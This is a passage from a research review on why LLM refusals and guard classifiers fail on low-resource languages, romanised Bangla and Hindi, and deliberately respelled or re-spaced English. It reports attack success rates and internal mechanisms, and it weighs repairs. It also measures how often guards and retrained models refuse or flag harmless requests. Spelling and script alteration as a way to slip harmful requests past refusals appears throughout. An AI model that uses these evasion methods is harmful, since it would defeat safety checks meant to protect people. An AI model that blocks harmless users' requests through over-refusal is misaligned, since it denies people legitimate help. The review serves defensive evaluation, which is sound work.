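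English scores stayed so high on the hard test that the English prompts may still have contained clues unrelated to harm. Balani and Panda describe a stricter English test in which Dominik Schwarz matched harmless prompts to harmful ones in both topic and wording, and the AUROC of a simpler kind of probe fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69. Aswal and Jaiswal's probes have not been tested in either way.

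### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request in a given language as harmful and still not refuse it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that this is common. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten well-resourced languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

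For each model, Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless requests in the well-resourced languages, and used the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction". A request's position along this direction is its harmfulness score. The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages than in the well-resourced ones.

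An invented example shows why a lower score can stop refusals. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 5. Harmful requests score 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones score 1 in English and −3 in Khmer. The model therefore refuses every harmful request in English and none in Khmer. Yet the gap between harmful and harmless requests is 7 points in both languages, so a probe with a suitable threshold would separate them.

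Aziz and colleagues then changed the activations to test whether the direction affects refusal. When they removed it at the most effective layer, refusals of harmful requests in the well-resourced languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding the direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although it had to be added more strongly there and the models still answered some requests. These results are good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but weaker evidence that low scores caused the original failures, because earlier research found that adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

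Balani and Panda object that the harmless requests in this study were clearly harmless, so the high AUROC may reflect topic rather than harm. The objection weakens the claim that the models recognise harm equally well in every language, but it doesn't affect the results of adding and removing the direction.

Other measurements make the transfer from English look much worse. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used translations that native speakers had corrected. They took the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English and calculated how much of it appears in each of four African languages. A share of 100% would mean that the model separates the prompts as strongly along the English direction as it does in English itself. These are the shares at layer 16 for literal translations:

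| Language (script) | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic (Ge'ez) | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa (Latin) | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili (Latin) | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi (Latin) | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

A small positive share is compatible with a high AUROC, because a difference can be small but consistent. A negative share is harder to reconcile with a high AUROC, because it means harmful prompts lie slightly towards the harmless side on average. Yet Aziz and colleagues found good separation in Amharic and Swahili on Qwen2.5. They used different prompts and a different but nearby layer, and they calculated the direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Any of these differences might explain the conflict, so neither result should be treated as a fixed property of the model. In both studies, some of the languages that do poorly use Latin script, and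 Amharic is not consistently the worst of the four that Oppong and colleagues tested.

*Minionese* uses more closely matched prompts. Each of its 385 harmful requests has a harmless counterpart that keeps the same sentence structure and length and differs only in the harmful phrases. Probes trained separately in each language reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all but the lowest-resource group, where the probes for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the late layers. Because each probe was trained on its own language, the high scores show that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in some form, but not that a refusal mechanism trained mainly on English can use that distinction.

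For romanised text, *Minionese* proposes a different failure, in which the representation of harm collapses before it reaches the refusal mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 99% of the harmful requests in romanised Hindi. But the benchmark counts every non-refusal as a successful attack, and its check for incoherent answers covers only their language, length and characters. If romanisation destroyed the meaning of the requests, many of the answers may have been useless, and the 99% figure would overstate the danger.

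### The first word of an answer

Li and colleagues looked for the lost signal at the point where the model chooses its first word. They measured it with the refusal score from their English experiments. This score, which they call the logit gap, is the logit of a refusing opening minus the logit of a compliant one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

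If "Sorry" has a logit of 12 and "Sure" has 7, the gap is 5, and the model is about 148 (*e*⁵) times as likely to begin with "Sorry" as with "Sure". A negative gap means a compliant opening is more likely.

The gap predicts actual refusals better in some models than in others. Its AUROC for telling refusals from other answers was 0.84 across four models, ranging from 0.66 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B.

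To find out where the gap comes from, Li and colleagues compared three models before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. These are the average gaps on 50 harmful requests with normal spelling:

| Model | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.6 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 | +15.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +2.6 | +9.0 |

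Alignment therefore creates most of the signal that altered spelling later weakens. Li and colleagues conclude that weak representations of rare tokens from pre-training do not drive the failure, but this doesn't follow. Alignment builds refusal on what the model learned in pre-training, so if some tokens were poorly represented then, the refusal that depends on them could also be weak. Measuring the gap on normally spelled requests can't rule this out.

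### Late layers and middle layers

Each layer adds numbers to a running total, and the final total determines the logits. Li and colleagues calculated how far each layer's addition directly favoured a refusing opening over a compliant one. In all five models, most layers pushed towards compliance, and a few in roughly the last 30% pushed harder towards refusal. In Qwen3 4B, one late layer contributed +53 towards refusal, which outweighed all the layers that pushed towards compliance.

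These direct contributions accounted for 65% to 87% of the gap. The method does not count the effect of an earlier layer that detects a dangerous word and passes the result on, so it shows where the model turns a warning into a word of refusal but not necessarily where the warning originates.

Patching can pick up such indirect effects. Li and colleagues altered the spacing inside words until the gap shrank or reversed, then copied activations from the unaltered request into the altered run. They did this only at the last position in the request, from which the model predicts its first word. The table shows the layer that added most to the restored gap in each model, based on 20 requests per model:

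| Model | Number of layers | Most effective layer | Share of the gap restored (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 19 | 38% ± 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 30% ± 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 34 | over 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 23% ± 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 9 | 20% ± 18 |

Li and colleagues describe the recovery as concentrated in particular layers in Qwen and Gemma, and spread across layers in Llama and Mistral. The intervals are too wide to separate the two groups firmly, since Qwen2.5's overlaps heavily with those of Llama and Mistral, and the researchers offer the labels only as a description of these five models. In every model except Gemma, the most effective layer comes before the late layers that directly favour refusal.

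Another set of patching results, on up to ten requests per model, is hard to reconcile with the procedure the researchers describe. Patching any of the first four layers restored 88% to 105% of the gap on average, while patching layers 25 to 28 restored only 4% to 21%. The procedure should produce the opposite pattern. The activations at the last position after the last layer completely determine the logits for the first word, so replacing them must restore the whole gap. In the first few layers, that position has received little information from the rest of the request, so replacing its activations should change little.

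The figures would make sense if they came from the reverse experiment, in which activations from the altered request replace those in the normal run. If so, the damage reaches the last position in Llama and Mistral mostly between layers 13 and 20, near the middle of the network, and the late layers then produce a weaker refusal as a result. This is only a guess, but it fits the layers in the table better than a failure confined to the last 30% of the network would.

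Aswal and Jaiswal argue that fragmentation makes a model give little weight to the pieces of a dangerous word. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the late layers attended to safety-related words from the last position. Splitting the words reduced this attention by 11% to 29% in the Qwen and Gemma models but increased it by 9% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. The gap collapsed in all five models, so a model can attend more to the pieces of a word and still become less likely to refuse.

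### When the first word flips

A negative gap does not guarantee a harmful answer. Li and colleagues examined 167 answers from four models after altered spacing turned the gap negative. Another model classified 18% of them as harmful and 30% as partly harmful. The paper reports these together as 48%, with a range from 29% for Qwen3 4B to 65% for Mistral. In the other 52%, the model refused, deflected, gave only general information or answered a different question.

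The judge assessed only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could have missed later refusals and harmful details. Even so, the first-word signal is clearly only one part of refusal. On these figures, counting every negative gap as a successful attack would overstate the danger about twofold, or more than fivefold if only fully harmful answers count as successes.

### Meaning, refusal and the split

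The evidence partly supports premise 2 of the fragmentation account, that the filter relied on the unsplit form of the harmful word. Alignment creates a refusal signal that works on normal spelling and weakens when the spelling changes, but the evidence doesn't show that the signal depends on whole tokens. The attention results count against the simplest version of the premise, and the Hindi results show that a model can keep most of its ability to distinguish harmful text in a language whose words it splits into many tokens.

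Evidence from the middle layers of Llama 3 and the guarded model's relevant answers in the earlier tests support premise 3, that the guarded model still understands the request. They don't show how much it understood, since a model can recover the topic of a request but miss the detail that makes it dangerous. The model may also have misunderstood the request in some of the 52% of flipped cases that led to no harmful answer.

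Premise 4, that the split itself causes the miss, remains unproven. Patching can show which activations affect refusal, but not which property of the altered text damaged them. An evaluator could apply the same probes and patches to the forced splits from the two-by-two design. If the warning signal faded at the same layers as it does for respelled words, the split would be a much more likely cause.

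The experiments that altered spelling tested only trained refusal in Latin-script text. The studies of Amharic, Hindi or Khmer in their own scripts compared different languages, so the amount of training data varied along with the tokens. None of them examined the internals of a guard model such as IndicGuard, which is trained specifically to label harm and has no separate step of deciding whether to help. Because its weights are open, an evaluator could train probes on its activations for Bangla-script prompts and apply them to romanised prompts that it wrongly labelled safe, with closely matched harmless prompts as a control. If the probes still detected harm in the middle layers, the information needed for a correct label would be present but unused, as Aziz and colleagues believe it is in chat models.

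## Repairs, and what they show about the cause

A repair that changes only one part of a filter or model also tests why the filter missed harmful text. If the filter recovers with the same tokeniser, fragmentation alone did not make the misses inevitable. If only a new tokeniser helps, that supports fragmentation as the cause. Every repair also needs to be checked for false positives on harmless text.

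### Training a guard on every written form

Kabir and colleagues built their own classifier, also called BanglaShield, by fine-tuning MuRIL, which has 237 million parameters. They trained it on 7,172 prompts in each of the three forms, 21,516 examples in total. It missed 0.7% of the unsafe test prompts in Bangla script, 1.0% of the code-mixed ones and 0.4% of the romanised ones. The three existing guards missed 30% to 63%.

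They also trained three versions on a single form each. The table gives macro-F1 scores on the four safety labels:

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

All four versions have the same tokeniser, so they split a romanised prompt into the same tokens. Adding the other two forms to the training data still raised the score on romanised prompts from 39.4 to 84.4. The version trained only on romanised text did badly on Bangla script even though MuRIL's vocabulary was designed for Indian scripts, which shows that a guard can fail on text its tokeniser handles well.

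MuRIL's pre-training included pairs of native and transliterated text, but safety labels learned in one script still did not carry over to the other. Only a weaker version of the fragmentation account remains, which is that unfamiliar tokens keep a model from recognising a word until training makes them familiar. The experiment can't show whether the unfamiliar part was the tokens, the letters or the spelling.

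Training BanglaShield on all three forms did not reduce its score on any of them. But its training and test prompts share their sources and romanisation model, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the datasets. Of the 108 test prompts from BanglaSafe, 88 are labelled Severe, so labelling all of them Severe would be right 81% of the time. BanglaShield was right 84% of the time on the BanglaSafe prompts in Bangla script.

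False alarms are also more common than they look. The reported scores for the Safe label imply that BanglaShield flagged about 17 of the 698 safe prompts in Bangla script and about 24 of the romanised ones. It made no errors on the 576 templated product reviews, so all the false alarms were among the other 122 safe prompts. It flagged roughly one in seven of those in Bangla script and one in five in romanised form. Bangla speakers whose prompts don't resemble the product reviews might find the filter quite obstructive.

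### Adding altered prompts to safety training

If safety training covers only tidy text, its datasets should contain few altered words. Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for three kinds of deliberate alteration and found none. They tested the search program on 270 prompts they had altered themselves. It caught at least 97% of two kinds of alteration at every strength. For the third kind, it caught 30% of the lightest alterations, 53% of the medium ones and all of the heaviest.

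If the examples are a fair sample, finding none in 30,000 means an alteration the program always catches probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 examples. For an alteration it catches only 30% of the time, the limit rises to about 1 in 3,000. The program looked for deliberate disguises and would miss an ordinary misspelling such as "markit", so the result doesn't measure how much informal spelling the datasets contain. It also doesn't cover the private data that companies use for safety training.

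Li and colleagues then trained five models on the missing examples, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a given reply, here a refusal. In DPO, it learns to favour the better of two replies to the same prompt. With both methods, they trained only a small set of added parameters, and half of the harmful training prompts contained alterations.

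The next table gives results for training sets of nominally 1,000 examples. Each of 200 harmful requests was tried in up to 200 altered versions. Attack success is the percentage of these requests for which at least one version produced an answer that a judge model rated at least partly harmful. Over-refusal is the percentage of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Attack success: before | Fine-tuned | DPO | Over-refusal: before | Fine-tuned | DPO |
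|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0 | 6.0 | 35.5 | 7.2 | 66.8 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.0 | 1.5 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 66.8 | 5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 11.2 | 30.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 4.4 | 32.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning helped three of the five models (Llama, Gemma and Mistral), but only by making them refuse more requests of every kind. This is clearly right for Llama and Gemma, which became much harder to attack but refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Mistral hardly improved, since the success rate of attacks on it fell by less than five points.

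The researchers also devised a test to distinguish a selective repair from a general rise in refusal. Altered spacing can turn a model's first-word signal from refusal to compliance, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that the model wrongly refuses. A selective repair should make this harder for harmful requests only. In Llama, the share of refusals that the researchers could reverse fell from 65% to 10% for harmful requests and from 68% to zero for harmless ones. Qwen3 came closest to a selective repair, with the share falling from 79% to 55% for harmful requests and hardly changing for harmless ones, but attack success barely changed.

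Li and colleagues say that altered examples are "necessary but not sufficient" for a repair, but their own control casts doubt on whether they are necessary. When they fine-tuned Llama in the same way on harmful prompts with normal spelling, over-refusal rose to 67.6%, almost the same level as with altered prompts. The share of refusals of harmful requests that they could reverse fell by 49 points, compared with 55 when the training included alterations, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the change in Llama seems to have come from the extra refusal training, whatever the spelling.

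DPO did not cause over-refusal, but it did not reliably reduce attack success either. Attack success fell for Mistral, but when the researchers repeated the training four times on a smaller dataset, changing only the random seed, the results were 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. On Llama, six runs with larger datasets gave 35% to 42%, about where the model had started. The measured rate for the same set of answers also varied by up to 18 points depending on the judge model, so small differences in the table mean little. These methods changed few parameters, so more extensive training might work better.

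The replies in the training data matter too. In a pilot, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the models then refused only 8% to 17% of harmful prompts. Many of those replies partly answered a dangerous question and were preferred only because the alternative was more harmful. A developer who adds romanised prompts to such a dataset could teach a model to answer them.

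### Matching the English output

Aswal and Jaiswal tried a repair that uses no refusal examples. Their probes on Llama 3 8B had stopped working on respelled Hindi–English requests in the later layers, so they froze the model up to layer 17 and retrained the layers above. The original model's output for the English version of a request became the target for the new model's output for the respelled version. Training minimised

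loss = [1 − cos(*h*ᴱ, *h*ᴿ)] + *τ*² KL(*p*ᴱ ‖ *p*ᴿ).

The first term, averaged over the retrained layers, compares the mean activations for the English version (*h*ᴱ) and the respelled version (*h*ᴿ), and is zero when they point in the same direction. The second term measures how far the respelled version's next-token probabilities (*p*ᴿ) are from the English version's (*p*ᴱ), with *τ* = 2 to smooth both sets.

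Here is an invented example that leaves out the smoothing. Suppose the model begins with a refusal 95% of the time in English but 40% of the time for the respelled request, and otherwise complies. The KL term is

0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.40) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.60) ≈ 0.70.

If training raises the 40% figure to 90%, the term falls to about 0.02. The model has then learned to refuse the respelled request because it refuses the English one, without anyone labelling either request as harmful.

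Aswal and Jaiswal tested the result on 521 harmful requests that fine-tuned models had respelled automatically. The rate of harmful answers fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Among answers that were not refusals, 91% were relevant, compared with 94% before. The tokeniser and lower layers had not changed, so the pieces of the respelled words must still have carried enough information about the harm for the upper layers to use.

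The repair is less informative about where the fault lies. Aswal and Jaiswal present it as causal evidence for a boundary at layer 17, but they would need to show that retraining other layers works less well. Their probe scores also recovered to between 0.9 and 0.99 in the later layers, which is unsurprising because the training objective directly rewards similar activations there.

These rates cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the retrained model also refuses harmless respelled ones. The model needs to copy its helpful English behaviour as well as its refusals, so that a user who types "markit" in a question about opening hours still gets an answer. Both the training data and the test should therefore include harmless pairs.

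### A guard that receives the same tokens

A separate guard was the most successful defence that Li and colleagues tested on altered English. They placed Llama Guard 3 in front of two models:

| Guarded model | Attack success: no guard | With Llama Guard 3 | Over-refusal: no guard | With Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 12.0% |

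The Llama result is an unusually good test of the fragmentation account. Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the guard and the guarded model split every altered word in the same way. The guarded model often failed to refuse, yet the guard flagged about 95% of some 40,000 altered inputs. A model used only as a filter could therefore usually detect the harm despite the splits. The two models differ in their later training, so that must explain the gap.

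However, the guard may have flagged some inputs because they looked strange. The over-refusal test can't rule this out because it used harmless requests in normal spelling. Llama Guard 3 flagged a fifth of safe prompts in romanised Bangla, which is a reason to suspect the same problem here. An evaluator should test the guard on harmless requests with the same alterations before recommending it to people who often write that way.

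The same guard missed over a third of the Severe prompts in Bangla script, all of which used ordinary spelling. Llama 3's tokeniser splits Bangla heavily, but heavy splitting did not stop the guard from detecting harm in altered English. Bangla is not one of the eight languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports. This suggests that the guard can process split words in a language its training covers well, and that poor language coverage is a large part of its trouble with Bangla. Splitting may still add to the problem, because a guard trained on few examples of a language is less able to recognise a word from its pieces.

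### Guards for many languages

Labelled safety data for every language and written form would be expensive, so developers hope that training in some languages will carry over to others. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a guard on 13 languages to cover 100. They translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 and ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. They grouped the languages with the most similar average activations into eight clusters, and fine-tuned XLM-R on one or two well-resourced languages from each.

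The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Across six tests, the larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages that were not in its safety training. On a separate set of requests that switch between languages, the smaller version scored 93.2, compared with 90.6 for PolyGuard and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3.

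F1 can make an over-cautious guard look good. Half the requests in JBB-Behaviors, one of the six tests, are harmful, so a guard that flags every request scores 66.7. The larger version of CREST scored 78.1 on this test in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, and the smaller version scored only 62.4 in Thai. In some languages, CREST was therefore little or no better than flagging every request. Nearly all of its non-English training data and tests are machine-translated.

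Bansal and Mishra attribute CREST's weaker results in Icelandic to the language's complex word forms, which tokenisers split into many pieces. The smaller version of CREST averaged 78.5 in Icelandic and about 82 to 83 in Galician, Slovenian and Afrikaans, which also use Latin letters. But Bansal and Mishra don't compare token counts with scores, and the gap could also arise because Icelandic is harder to translate.

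In the same study, a guard trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, almost as well as one trained on Assamese (84.7). Hindi uses Devanagari and Assamese uses a form of the Bengali script, so the two languages share few tokens. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training attaches only to particular tokens. XLM-R had learned about both languages in pre-training, and what the guard learned from the Hindi safety labels apparently carried over to Assamese through that shared knowledge.

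PolyGuard's safety training transferred better to Bangla script than to romanised Bangla. Its 1.9 million training examples cover 17 languages but not Bangla, yet in tests by Kabir and colleagues PolyGuard caught most of the Severe prompts in Bangla script and far fewer in romanised text. A likely reason is that the underlying Qwen model had processed far more Bangla in its own script than in Latin letters, though Kabir and colleagues did not test this.

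In Bangla script, PolyGuard and IndicGuard also blocked over 60% of the Offensive prompts, many of which a model should answer, according to the benchmark paper. Switching to code-mixed text made little difference. A good score on CREST's language-switching test would not show how a guard treats romanised text, because that test keeps each language in its own script.

### Normalising spelling and script

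A developer can convert unusual text to a standard form before the filter processes it, instead of training the filter to recognise more forms. A program might remove invisible characters, turn decorative letters into plain ones, correct misspellings or convert romanised Bangla back into Bangla script.

Li and colleagues tested how often normalisation restored a model's refusal of an altered request. For some kinds of change, it did so 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. For another, it never did on four of the five models, although some of these results rest on three requests or fewer. Normalisation works only when a program can recover the original text from the altered version.

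Normalisation restores the spelling as well as the tokens, so a model that had never learned to refuse the altered spelling would also refuse once the text was normalised. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the successes as a sign that refusal depends on tokenisation and not on meaning.

Normalisation risks changing what ordinary users wrote. A spelling corrector designed for English might turn *kal*, "tomorrow" in romanised Bangla, into "call". Converting to Bangla script is safer but still requires guesswork, because one romanised spelling can stand for several words. Hassan and Hossain's filter reduces the risk by adding the normalised text to the original instead of replacing it. A filter that checks each version separately has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages in each version and the errors are independent, it will flag about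 4% of them in at least one.

SmoothLLM does the opposite and adds variation. It makes several randomly altered copies of a request, gives them all to the model and follows the majority. Attacks still succeeded on 4.5% to 20.2% of the requests that the models had refused in normal spelling. Over-refusal fell on four of the five models, probably because one mistaken refusal could no longer decide the outcome. Li and colleagues' set-up runs the model ten times per request, and the defence does not stop harmful requests that the model would have answered anyway. Random changes may also damage romanised Bangla more than English, since the model was trained on less of it.

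### Reasoning before answering

Some models can generate a passage of reasoning before their answer. When Li and colleagues turned this on for Qwen3 4B, attacks succeeded on 3 of 200 requests (1.5%), down from 11 (5.5%). They examined 154 reasoning passages and found explicit safety reasoning in 99% of the refusals. The model often wrote out the altered words in their normal spelling before it complied or refused.

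This fits the fragmentation account well, because writing a word normally turns it back into familiar tokens that the refusal mechanism can use. The result also supports the premise that the model understood the request. But reasoning might make a model more careful with any harmful request, whatever its spelling. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need to know how much reasoning helps when the same requests are spelled normally.

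The benefit does not extend to every model. When two models without a built-in reasoning mode were told to analyse each request first, Mistral's refusal rate on 50 altered requests rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%.

Asking a model to classify a prompt without reasoning seems to help less. Kabir and colleagues calculated that if each of their six language models refused every prompt it had itself classified as Harmful or Severe, average compliance with dangerous requests would fall by only about five points, both in Bangla script and in romanised text. When classifying prompts, the models made much the same mistakes as when answering them.

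A standing reminder to be responsible cut attack success on Llama from 37% to 11% in Li and colleagues' tests, but it also raised over-refusal from 7.2% to 25.6%. Reasoning may also lead to more refusals of harmless text, and it makes every answer slower and more expensive. It is unlikely to help a model that can't read romanised Bangla, because such a model has no correct spelling to recover.

### Changing the tokens

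The repairs described so far leave the tokeniser unchanged. Vocabulary expansion adds whole words or longer pieces to the tokeniser for scripts it splits heavily, then trains the model further to use them. This reduces token counts, as Raj and colleagues showed by extending a tokeniser for Indian languages, but a lower count does not guarantee a safer filter.

Adding a word to the vocabulary can make a filter miss it, as the toy classifier shows. After retraining, the classifier recognised "markit" from three pieces with a weight of 1.67 each, which gave a probability of 0.95. If the developer then adds "markit" as a single token and, as is common, sets its starting values to the average of its old pieces, the new token has a weight of 1.67. The total is −2 + 1.67 = −0.33 and the probability falls to 0.42, so the filter misses a word it caught before the upgrade. A guard therefore needs new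 safety training after its vocabulary changes. If the new pieces are all in native script, people who write in Latin letters benefit little from the change.

Varied segmentation splits the same training text in many ways, using the same vocabulary, so that a model doesn't come to depend on one split. Its results on ordinary questions were mixed. It made Steger and colleagues' model almost unaffected by unusual splits, but Ghosh and Jyothi found that it did not narrow the gap. It would test the account better than any of the repairs above, because it changes the splits but not the letters. A developer could train two copies of a guard on the same prompts, one with normal splits and one with varied splits, and compare their miss rates on respelled text. An improvement without more false alarms would be strong evidence that splitting matters. The change would affect users little, since the guard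 would still receive their messages in the normal way.

Byte-level models treat every byte as a token instead of using learned pieces. Li and colleagues mention tokeniser-free models as a possible remedy but did not test one. The byte-level model in *TokSuite* performed fairly well on altered text. The drawback is extra computation, mainly for people who use native scripts. The Bangla sentence about the market takes 48 tokens in such a model, compared with 19 when romanised. Comparing every token with every other then takes more than six times as much work, because that work grows with the square of the length.

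The romanised *bajare* shares no bytes with বাজারে, so a byte-level guard would still have to learn that they are the same word, just as an ordinary guard does. If it caught misspelled English but still missed romanised Bangla, the way a tokeniser merges letters into pieces could not explain the remaining failures.
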